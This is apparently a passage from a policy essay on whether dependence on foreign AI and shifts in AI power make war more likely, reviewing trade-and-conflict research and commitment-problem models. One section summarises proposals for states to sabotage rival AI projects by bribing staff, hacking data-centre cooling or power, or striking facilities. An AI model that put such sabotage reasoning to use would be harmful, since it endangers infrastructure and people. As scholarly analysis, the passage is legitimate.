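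"Economic Shocks and Conflict: Evidence from Commodity Prices" found that export price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. Higher prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly, so a loss of income may be more dangerous where people are already fighting. This is strong evidence against a simple link from lost export income to breakdown. It may not apply as well to AI, because commodity prices often recover, while workers whom AI has replaced may not expect their old jobs to come back.

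The growth of Chinese exports after 1990 was a more lasting shock. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American areas whose factories made the same things as China's with areas whose factories didn't. It used Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand. The areas that competed with China lost more manufacturing jobs and had lower wages. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 per person, a small part of the lost income.

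The United States could have taxed the people and companies that gained from this trade, but it did little for those who lost. A producer state's ability to tax the winners is an advantage only if its politicians choose to use it.

The shock did change how people voted. The same economists, working with Kaveh Majlesi, found that exposed areas moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. They calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) used a similar method in 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007. They found that radical-right parties won about 1.7 percentage points more of the vote in regions with one standard deviation more exposure.

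In Germany, Christian Dippel, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich found that import competition increased an area's support for the far right, while new opportunities to export reduced it. AI could similarly calm politics in some regions of a dependent state while causing anger in others, even if the national average hardly changed.

Budget cuts may be the most direct link to unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that European countries had more demonstrations, riots and strikes between 1919 and 2008 when governments cut spending. Tax increases had little effect. If this pattern holds for AI, a government with a budget shortfall would do better to raise taxes on consumption than to cut unemployment benefits.

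Greece shows how much a rich democracy can endure. Its economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, roughly three times the loss in the example, and unemployment rose above 27 per cent. Foreign creditors set conditions for its budget. Greeks held general strikes, abandoned the parties that had governed them for decades, and in 2012 gave about 7 per cent of the vote to the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn. But there was no coup or civil war, and governments still changed through elections. Greece did, however, receive large loans from its European partners, which a country in dispute with its AI supplier might not get.

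Poorer democracies are more fragile. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, about $6,000 in 1985 prices. France, Japan and most of the other middle powers are far above that level. The Philippines and several other countries that export office work are below it, so a lasting loss of those exports would be more dangerous for them than a larger bill for foreign AI would be for France.

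## Whether economic dependence makes war more or less likely

Premise 6 is that dependence on foreign AI, together with unequal growth in power, makes war more likely. Frontier AI is too new for anyone to test the part about dependence directly. But people have debated since the eighteenth century whether countries that depend on each other's trade fight less, and for the past half-century researchers have had enough data to test it.

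### Four views of trade and war

Liberals think trade prevents war by making it more expensive. This argument requires war to interrupt trade, which it usually does. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) cites work by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor covering 1870 to 1997, which found that war cut trade between enemies by 85 per cent and their trade with neutral countries by 12 per cent. The argument also requires the lost trade to be significant compared with the deaths and destruction. Glick and Taylor estimated that the Second World War cost the countries fighting it the equivalent of a permanent 6.6 per cent of GDP, and that lost trade added another 2.5 per cent.

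Realists reply that states have to worry about who controls their supplies because no higher authority protects them. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) summarises Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin as arguing that interdependence creates vulnerability, which in turn creates conflict. A state that can't do without foreign oil may try to seize an oilfield. This worry is greatest for goods that are hard to replace, as AI would be if premise 2 came true.

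The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that economic dependence can make war more or less likely, depending on how much trade leaders expect in future. Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country if it continues, and the country would lose 15 if its partner cut it off, because it has built its economy around the trade. If leaders think trade will continue with probability p, peace is worth 10p − 15(1 − p) to them. At p = 0.9 that is 7.5, and at p = 0.5 it is −2.5. If seizing the goods it trades for by force would be worth −2, war becomes the better choice once p falls below 0.52, even though the country is no more dependent than before.

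Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) emphasizes information more than cost. Two states may fight because neither can tell whether the other is bluffing. If a leader in a country with open capital markets threatens war, investors take their money out, and a leader who keeps threatening anyway is probably serious. The other side can then make a concession before fighting starts. On this view, investors' ability to punish a threat matters more than how much two countries trade. Gartzke found that open markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests accounted for much of the peace that other researchers had credited to democracy.

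### How researchers test these views

The standard unit of data is a pair of states in one year. Two hundred states make 19,900 pairs, or about a million observations over 50 years. For each observation, researchers record whether the pair had a militarised dispute, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. Most use data from the Correlates of War project, which grades disputes from 1 (no military action) to 5 (a war with at least 1,000 military deaths).

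States have fought fewer than 150 wars with each other since 1815, too few for reliable statistics, so most studies also count lesser disputes. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) counts displays of force, uses of force and wars between 1950 and 2000, and less than a fifth of its 2,390 cases were wars. A finding that something "increases conflict" may therefore mostly concern troop movements, border violations and blockades.

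The usual measure of dependence is the value of trade between two states divided by each state's GDP. This gives each pair two figures, and many studies use the lower one, on the theory that the less dependent state is freer to start a fight. If trade with the United States were worth 5 per cent of Portugal's GDP but 0.05 per cent of America's, the pair would score 0.05. Researchers then use a regression to test whether pairs with higher scores have fewer disputes, after allowing for factors such as distance, alliances and military strength.

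### What the studies found and why they disagree

In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), Oneal and Russett studied "politically relevant" pairs of states (neighbours, or pairs that include a major power) from 1950 to 1985. They found that states had fewer disputes if they traded more with each other, and also if they traded more in total. In their 2001 book *Triangulating Peace*, which used data going back to the 1880s, they estimated that a pair had roughly two-fifths fewer disputes if its less dependent member was one standard deviation more dependent on the trade.

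Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that from 1870 to 1938, low to moderate interdependence seemed to reduce disputes, but extensive interdependence increased them. It had little effect on whether disputes became wars.

#### Different measures

Barbieri measured each partner's share of a state's total trade instead of comparing trade with GDP. If the two shares are x and y:

- Salience, or how important the relationship is, equals √(xy).
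- Symmetry equals 1 − |x − y|.
- Interdependence equals salience times symmetry.

If a small state does half its trade with a large neighbour, and the neighbour does 5 per cent of its trade with the small state, salience is 0.158, symmetry is 0.55 and interdependence is 0.087.

These figures would be the same whether the small state traded a lot or hardly at all. A nearly closed economy that sends half its few exports to one neighbour looks heavily dependent by Barbieri's measure, although losing those exports would do it little harm. Trade relative to GDP is closer to what the liberal argument is about. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), the liberals Russett and Oneal reran the analysis with their critics' methods on data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

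#### Distance

Neighbours trade more than distant states, and they have more to fight about, such as borders, rivers and ethnic minorities. A study that ignores distance can therefore make trade appear to cause war when the real cause is a shared border. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance.

#### Conflict that reduces trade

Trade and peace could also go together because states trade less with countries they are fighting or expect to fight. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) used data from 1950 to 1992 to estimate both effects at once, with one equation for trade and one for disputes. Conflict clearly reduced trade, but the effect of trade on conflict disappeared.

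Håvard Hegre, John Oneal and Bruce Russett (2010) reanalysed the data and concluded that the 2004 result came from not controlling properly for the size of the two states. Large states trade more and also get into more disputes. When both equations included size and distance, trade again reduced conflict. They also argued that the 2004 result made little sense, because leaders who care about trade should have at least some reason to avoid conflict if it destroys trade.

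Nobody disputes that conflict can also reduce trade. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) found that military conflict and hostility over trade both reduce trade substantially, while routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect. It estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

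#### A natural experiment

Researchers can get round this problem by looking at trade that grew for reasons unrelated to politics, as Kleinman and colleagues did in their study of political alignment. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air freight between 1962 and 2014. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel about 14,000 kilometres, but a plane can fly there in under 3,000. Air freight made much less difference between Germany and Norway, where the sea route was already short.

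A study found that doubling trade between two countries reduced the probability of a militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent, according to a CSIS article co-written by one of the researchers. More trade also made disputes less severe and governments less likely to see each other as rivals. The result was similar for the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia.

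This is the best evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict. Its main weakness is that planes also carry tourists, students and diplomats, so some of the effect may come from people meeting each other. The absolute reduction is also small when disputes are already unlikely. For neighbours with a 5 per cent annual chance of a dispute, the 30 per cent reduction from doubling trade would prevent about one dispute every 67 years.

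#### Lopsided trade and autocracies

The average effect of trade on conflict can hide differences between kinds of relationship. Erik Gartzke and Oliver Westerwinter (2016) distinguished how much two states trade from how unequal their dependence is and how many other partners they have. They found that unequal dependence tended to go with more disputes, even though trade itself can promote peace.

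Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, used data from 1976 to 2014 to compare pairs of states by type of government. For two democracies, more trade was associated with fewer disputes. The estimated effect was about a quarter as large for a democracy and an autocracy, and indistinguishable from zero for two autocracies. Ito attributes the difference to voters' ability to punish a government that attacks an important trading partner. Even between democracies, the effect was tiny in absolute terms, with a doubling of trade lowering the annual probability of a dispute by at most 0.05 percentage points.

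More trade between two states probably makes them somewhat less likely to fight, at least if they are democracies. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Trade with one country and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues asked why disputes had not become rarer as world trade grew. They argue that trade with a rival increases the economic loss from a war with that rival, while trade with other countries reduces it, because a country that loses one supplier can buy from the others.

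In one model, two leaders bargain over a dispute. Each leader knows privately how badly a war would hurt their own country, and each has a reason to understate this to get better terms. If both understate it too much, the talks fail and they fight, although both would have preferred a deal. Talks fail less often when war would do more total harm to the two countries, because more of the possible agreements are then better for both than fighting.

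This argument holds only if a war leaves trade with other countries mostly intact. They found that a dispute reduced trade between the two opponents by 22 to 38 per cent, depending on the method, and that this trade took about 17 years to return to normal. Trade with third countries fell by about 5 per cent at most.

Their main test covered 223,788 pair-years with 1,223 disputes. They measured trade four years before each observation, so that a dispute could not have caused the low trade in the same year. They then used the results to estimate how the risk in 2000 would have differed if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. These are the figures for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart:

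| Trade levels | Annual chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other back at the 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else back at the 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at the 1970 level | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation raised the risk of war between close neighbours by about a fifth but made almost no difference for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

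They also expect globalisation to make world wars less likely, though they could not test this. In a world war, most of a country's alternative suppliers are either on the enemy's side or fighting too, so it has few others to buy from.

#### How well the result holds up

The effect of trade with everyone else was robust in their data. The effect of trade between the two states was less so, and it disappeared when they compared each pair only with its own past. They attributed this to poor trade records for countries that had been fighting, and found the effect again when they used changes in trade with other causes, including Europe's tariff reductions for poor countries.

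Ito repeated the analysis for 1976 to 2014 and found that neither kind of trade had a significant effect on conflict four years later. Both effects appeared when Ito compared trade and conflict in the same year, but then conflict could be affecting trade. Ito also found what looked like an error in the tariff variable and could not reproduce the original result after correcting it.

Other studies contradict the finding that trade with third countries makes local wars more likely. Oneal and Russett had found that total trade promotes peace. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, who also used data for 1950 to 2000, found that openness to trade with the whole world reduced conflict, though less between neighbours than between distant countries. The hypothesis is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed, and any inference from it about AI is weaker still.

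### Neighbours who buy AI from the same supplier

No study has tested how AI purchases affect war between neighbours. But the theory suggests that two neighbours would have less to lose by fighting if both came to rely on AI from one distant supplier and bought less from each other as a result. AI could also reduce the economic damage of a war by doing the work of people called up to fight.

Thoenig gives a simple formula that shows how this might work. For a war between states of similar strength, the cost to each, as a percentage of its consumption, is approximately:

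cost = 8 + 0.461b − 0.054m

Here b is the percentage of the country's spending on tradable goods that goes to the enemy's products, and m is the percentage that goes to products from the rest of the world. The 8 is the productivity loss. The second term is positive because war makes the enemy's products much harder to get. The third is negative because imports from the rest of the world become only slightly more expensive, while home production suffers badly, so a country that buys more of those imports is better protected.

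Suppose each neighbour spends 5 per cent of its budget on the other's products and 40 per cent on imports from elsewhere. Both then start spending 10 per cent on AI from the distant supplier, cutting 2 percentage points from their spending on each other's products and 8 from their spending on their own. In the table, a "cut-off" means that war disrupts AI supplies as badly as it disrupts trade between enemies. The last column uses Thoenig's calibration for the chance that the two will settle a serious dispute without war.

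| Case | Cost of war to each neighbour | Chance of a peaceful settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8.1% | almost 100% |
| Both buy AI, and the supplier serves both during a war | 6.7% | 67% |
| The supplier would cut off both | 11.0% | 100% |
| The supplier would cut off only one | 11.0% for that one, 6.7% for the other | 100% |

The direction of these estimated effects is more reliable than their size. Thoenig warns against treating such estimates as definitive, and the model leaves out all non-economic factors, including national pride and alliances. The drop in the chance of a settlement to 67 per cent depends on AI displacing the neighbours' trade with each other. If AI replaced only domestic products, the cost of war would be 7.6 per cent and the chance of a settlement 87 per cent.

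The effect of shared dependence on the risk of war depends mostly on what the supplier would do if war broke out. If the supplier would stay neutral and keep selling, shared dependence reduces what each neighbour would lose by going to war. If both neighbours expect to lose their AI, they have a strong reason to stay at peace, especially if the AI is hard to replace. Greece and Turkey, for example, had 23 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2014, and both are American allies. If the United States made clear that it would suspend AI services to whichever of them attacked first, the threat might restrain both.

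The threat would only work if the two neighbours believed it. They might not, because a developer would lose two customers by carrying it out, and Washington might prefer one side for other reasons. In the last row of the table, the neighbour that would lose its AI gives up something worth about 2.2 per cent of its consumption to avoid war (half the difference between the two costs). The supplier's preference can thus decide a local dispute without a war.

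Martin and colleagues note that their result could reverse for goods that are used together, such as parts for the same machine. AI might also increase trade between neighbours by translating contracts and handling customs forms, and they would then lose more in a war.

The AI industry's demand for resources could make war between the neighbours more likely if both claim something the industry wants. Thoenig describes models in which two states compete harder for a resource when they can sell it to a third country. For example, a disputed river is worth more to both sides if its hydropower can run a foreign developer's data centre.

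### Suppliers and their customers

The realist fear is mostly about a different pair, the supplier and the country that depends on it. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) explains why unequal dependence between two rivals may lead to concessions instead of war. In their model, the chance of war depends on the sum of what the two sides would lose from it, while the concessions depend on the difference. If each side would lose 10, neither has to concede anything on average. If the customer would lose 19 and the supplier 1, the chance of war is the same, but the customer concedes 9.

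Their estimates for the United States and China follow this pattern. In the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth about 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace. As Americans came to rely on Chinese goods, these concessions shrank, and by about 2015 they had disappeared. The same growth in trade raised the total cost of a war, which made war less likely.

The concessions are model estimates, since nobody can observe them directly. The model assumes that unequal dependence doesn't affect how well each side can judge the other's intentions. If it does, the inequality could raise the risk of war, which might help explain Gartzke and Westerwinter's result.

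Even so, the model supports the earlier point that a supplier able to coerce its customer has little need to fight it. Customers are unlikely to attack either, because most countries that depend on American AI are far weaker than the United States, and many rely on it for their defence. Ito found that in unequal pairs of states, the one with the larger economy was more likely to use force.

War would also be a bad way to get AI. An army can occupy an oilfield and pump the oil, but a captured data centre would still depend on foreign suppliers, and the developer could delete the model before the soldiers arrived. In the earlier example of Copeland's theory, a country goes to war because it can seize what it expects to lose. If seizing AI is nearly impossible, a war might be worth −30 instead of −2. The country would then stay at peace even if it were certain to be cut off, because it would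 lose only 15 from the cut-off, compared with 30 from war.

Copeland's theory is still useful for predicting when relations will get worse. A country that expects to keep its access can depend heavily on a supplier without much concern, while one that expects to lose it has reason to look for other suppliers, hoard chips or join a rival bloc. The American export order of June 2026 hardly changed how much AI other countries used, but it probably made them less confident of keeping their access. The danger of war is greater if the threatened state is strong and what it needs is within reach of its army or navy, as oil was for Japan in 1941.

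#### Russia and Ukraine

Reducing dependence doesn't guarantee safety. Thoenig estimates that a major war with Russia would have cost Ukraine 18 per cent of its consumption in the mid-1990s but less than 9 per cent by 2018, because Ukraine had come to trade more with other countries. The concessions it would have had to make to keep the peace fell from 4.6 per cent of consumption in 1999 to 1 per cent. Ukraine had gained autonomy, but both countries had less to lose from a war.

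This one case is limited evidence. The model's estimated chance of settling a dispute peacefully was 100 per cent until 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and 94 per cent in 2018, four years before the full invasion. Other considerations evidently mattered more to the Russian government than economic costs.

#### What the trade figures miss

Countries still pay so little for AI that standard trade data would barely reflect their dependence on it. As in the earlier hospital example, the amount a customer pays is a poor guide to what it would lose without the service. Researchers who want to test premise 6 will need to estimate that loss directly.

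#### Sovereign AI and rival blocs

Mayer and colleagues find that if the United States reduced its dependence on China, it would have to concede less in disputes, but both countries would have less reason to avoid war. In their main scenario, the danger of war is a reason to trade more, and it lowers the best American tariff on Chinese goods from 13 to 8 per cent.

The same trade-off applies in principle to sovereign AI, but it is easy to resolve for a country like France. A French fallback model would give France more autonomy, and war with the United States is so unlikely that the model could hardly affect the risk.

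The question is harder to resolve for the two producer states. They don't rely on each other's models, but they do rely on each other for chips, minerals and customers, and each is trying to reduce that dependence. Washington has also considered making its partners choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. If most countries joined one bloc or the other and stopped trading across the divide, a war between the blocs would interrupt much less trade. This is the kind of war that Martin and colleagues expect global trade to prevent.

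## Whether rapid shifts in power lead to preventive war

The other half of premise 6 is that unequal growth in power makes war more likely. A state that expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war while it is still strong. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. AI could give states the same motive if a rival seemed about to gain a lead they could not overcome.

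### Why a declining state might fight

War wastes lives and money, so there is nearly always a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, because nobody can enforce the promise.

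Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, such as the income from a gas field in two successive years. They can divide each prize peacefully or fight. A war today decides who gets both prizes, while a war tomorrow decides only the second. Either war costs each side 0.1. One state is declining, and would win a war today with probability 0.7 but a war tomorrow with probability 0.3.

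1. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
2. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole prize, which is 1.
3. Tomorrow, fighting would bring the declining state only 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rising state therefore offers it 0.2 and keeps 0.8.
4. Waiting yields at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the declining state fights today.

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.7 of each prize. It would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from a war today. But tomorrow the rising state could demand 0.8, and the declining state would have to accept. The declining state expects this, so it rejects the deal, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. It fears the peace terms it would have to accept later and, as Fearon points out, need not fear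 a later attack.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, it can expect 0.4 from fighting tomorrow. Waiting can then yield 1.4, which is all of today's prize plus that 0.4, so peace is possible. The declining state can expect 0.7 of today's prize if it fights, so the rising state can compensate it by at most 0.3 today. That is enough to make up for a loss of 0.2 tomorrow, but not for a loss of 0.4.

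The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Case | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance falls to 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| Chance falls to 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace possible |
| Chance falls to 0.3, but the declining state makes tomorrow's offer | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace possible |
| Chance falls to 0.5 and stays there for two periods | 2.0 | 1.9 | War |
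| Chance falls to 0.3, and war costs each side 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace possible |

The third case follows Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where the declining state makes the offers. The rising state could get 0.6 by fighting tomorrow, so the declining state offers it 0.6 and keeps 0.4. War then requires a bigger fall, to below 0.2. The danger therefore depends partly on who has more bargaining power tomorrow. But Powell agrees with Fearon that large and rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know all the facts.

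The fourth case adds a third prize, and the declining state stays weak for two periods instead of one. It loses something in both, but the rising state can compensate it only in the present. A lasting lead in AI would therefore be more dangerous than one that rivals could close in three to ten months, which is how far open-weight models have recently lagged.

The theory has some historical support. German leaders accepted a high risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. But Fearon notes that they hoped Russia would back down, and concludes that the preventive motive probably combined with other causes, such as uncertainty about who was bluffing, to make war more likely.

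### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build such a system alone. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. If the rival kept control, it might use the system to invent weapons that left other states at its mercy.

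Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threatened states to sabotage the project instead. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. A state could start by spying on the project, then bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with the model. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station and, as a last resort, fire missiles. A state that expects this response has little reason to attempt a monopoly.

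Sabotage can be worthwhile even when war is not. In the example, the declining state gets 0.2 tomorrow if power shifts and could get at least 0.6 if it doesn't. A cyberattack with a 50% chance of preventing the shift would raise the state's expected share from 0.2 to 0.4. If the state spent the equivalent of 0.05 on the attack, its net gain would be 0.15.

Data centres are difficult to protect from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

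They also propose ways to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments would agree in advance which projects were unacceptable and what responses to expect, and would build large data centres far from cities. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running a chatbot.

Secret sabotage is attractive because a victim who may blame a failed training run on ordinary bugs is less likely to retaliate. But a victim who blames bugs will fix them and try again, so the attack delays the project without deterring anyone. An attack that the victim can trace is a better deterrent, but it also gives the victim more reason to retaliate.

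*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled weapons no matter who wins the race. In the example, resilience raises what a state can get tomorrow without requiring it to trust anyone's promise.

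### Why an attack might fail or never happen

#### Uncertain timing

A government can't easily tell when a rival is about to pull ahead. It could attack too early and risk a war over a project that might have failed anyway, or wait so long that the rival may already have copied the model to other sites.

Uncertainty about whether power will shift also weakens the motive for war. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 with probability q and otherwise stay at 0.7. Waiting can then yield 1 + 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), or 1.6 − 0.4q. This is less than the 1.3 from fighting now only if q is above 75 per cent.

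*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that America's adversaries may doubt: that AI can give a state decisive power over others, that the United States is on course to get such AI, and that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. If an adversary thought the first was 80 per cent likely, and each of the others was 80 per cent likely given those before it, it would put the chance of all three at about 51 per cent, which in the example would be too low for it to go to war.

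This is reassuring only if leaders estimate the odds sensibly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. In one essay, Sarah Kreps argues that prolonged uncertainty about what rivals have is the main danger, because it invites miscalculation. In another, Karl Mueller writes that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it really is. RAND's research on the subject leads Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to ask in the newsletter Import AI (2025) whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI could become or to say little, since believing in powerful AI may make war more likely.

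#### Hard-to-find targets

A large data centre is easy to see from space, but in the same collection, Miles Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether its computers were doing civilian or military work. The developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere and move the training to other machines, so an attack on the data centre might not stop the work. If the cyberattack in the earlier example had only a one-in-ten chance of working, it would raise tomorrow's expected share by 0.04, less than the 0.05 given up to launch it.

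But the defender has a similar problem. Mueller points out that an AI industry has many weak points, including chip factories, power lines and researchers, and that an attacker can attack whichever one the defender has neglected. Delaying a project is therefore probably easier than ending it.

#### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI won't free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Building a perfect missile defence would involve similar problems.

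A declining state that has nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rising rival, and so less reason to start a preventive war. North Korea is far poorer than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state that keeps such weapons can refuse demands on vital matters even after falling far behind in AI.

The second is that attacking a nuclear-armed rival could be catastrophic. In the first version of the example, a moderate increase in the cost of war doesn't prevent an attack, because the rising state can exploit the declining state's greater reluctance to fight tomorrow. At a cost of 0.2, the declining state gets 1.2 from fighting and 1.1 from waiting. But once the cost exceeds 0.4, it would rather have all of today's prize and none of tomorrow's than fight. For most disputes, a nuclear war would cost far more than that.

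Fearon's argument gives strong reason to doubt that a government would launch a planned, all-out attack. It gives less reason to doubt that a government would try sabotage, since it might believe that its rival would not start a nuclear war over a damaged cooling system. Leaders in a crisis could also misread a cyberattack on a data centre as preparation for a more serious attack.

#### Slow adoption

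An AI system might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build it and soldiers would have to learn to use it. Fearon therefore expects a delay between having an idea and gaining military power from it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

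The delay gives rivals time to respond. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States develop the technology first, then steal or copy it and try to put it to use faster. In that case, an attack on American developers would destroy the research that China hoped to copy.

Hacking is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be built in factories. Fearon concedes that a state able to disable an enemy's military computers while protecting its own could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time. If AI causes a sudden shift in power, it will probably be through hacking.

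### Who could fight such a war

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of the research institute RAND examined whether AGI might tempt states into preventive attacks. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

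The two-period example can produce the same pattern. Suppose a state with a monopoly would win a war today with probability 0.9, falling to 0.5 once its rival catches up. Fighting yields 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 and waiting yields at most 1.4, so it attacks. Now suppose two states are evenly matched, and one expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 when the other gets AGI. Fighting yields 0.9 and waiting can yield 1.0, so peace is possible. The chance of winning falls by 0.4 in both cases, but only the state with the monopoly is likely enough to win today for fighting to be worthwhile.

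Some Americans are already thinking about such attacks. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the think tank suggested strikes on data centres, and many critics called the idea reckless. The proposal came from outside government, so it is weak evidence of American intentions. But Chinese officials can read it, and it may make American promises of restraint harder to believe.

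Most dependent states are too weak to fight a preventive war against a producer state. Russia is the most worrying exception because it has a large nuclear arsenal, is hostile to the United States, and has no frontier AI developers. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that states with powerful armed forces may feel pressure to use them before a lag in AI makes them less useful.

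#### Neighbours with unequal access

Regional rivals are more likely to fight over a shift in power if neither has nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had disputed with Armenia. AI could give one rival a similar advantage. If the United States promised to supply its newest military AI to one of two hostile states, the other would have a reason to attack before the delivery.

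The supplier could also prevent such a war. In Fearon's model, the commitment problem arises because no third party can enforce a deal. The supplier might enforce one with a threat like the one to Greece and Turkey in the earlier example, but giving both neighbours the same access at the same time would be simpler.

#### Hosts and chokepoints

A dependent state can also be drawn into another country's war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Hosting American data centres in exchange for access to AI may therefore make a country a target for America's enemies.

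Disputes over chokepoints are also dangerous because of a commitment problem, which Fearon says arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it feared that he would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell shows that concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly, but one that changes it suddenly, like giving up a mountain pass, can. Giving up Taiwan's chip factories may be such a concession if whoever controlled them could greatly outpace rivals in AI. A compromise over Taiwan would then be harder to reach than one over territory that wouldn't affect future strength.

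### Whether a dominant power would keep the peace

If one state got far ahead in AI, the result might be peaceful. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that the United States was too strong for any other state to try to overtake it. War between great powers is more likely when they are close enough in strength to disagree about who would win. When there is a clear leader, other states can see that a challenge would fail. They also have less reason to compete with one another, because the leader can restrain them.

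Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that American dominance had not been peaceful. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades made up less than 10 per cent of the country's history but more than 25 per cent of its time at war.

Monteiro attributes war to the position of weaker states that oppose the dominant power. During the Cold War, such a state could often ask the other superpower for protection. Without that option, such a state has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has a reason to attack before it gets them.

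The count of years exaggerates how often new wars began, because the war in Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years. The count also doesn't contradict Wohlforth's main claim, since none of the four wars was between great powers. Dominance may reduce the risk of the largest wars while increasing the number of wars against weak opponents.

AI dominance could have a similar effect. Allies that depended on the leading state for AI would probably be safe from it, though they might not be free to disagree with it. States outside its protection would be in more danger, especially if AI made them easier to attack.

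Wohlforth's argument is mainly about a lead that already exists, whereas a preventive war would happen while a state was still gaining one. American dominance followed the decline and collapse of the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear weapons and did not start a war to save its position. This is encouraging, but the Soviet Union declined because of its own economic and political failures, which attacking the United States would not have fixed. A government that blamed its decline on a rival's data centres might think that attacking them would help.

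### Promises built into chips

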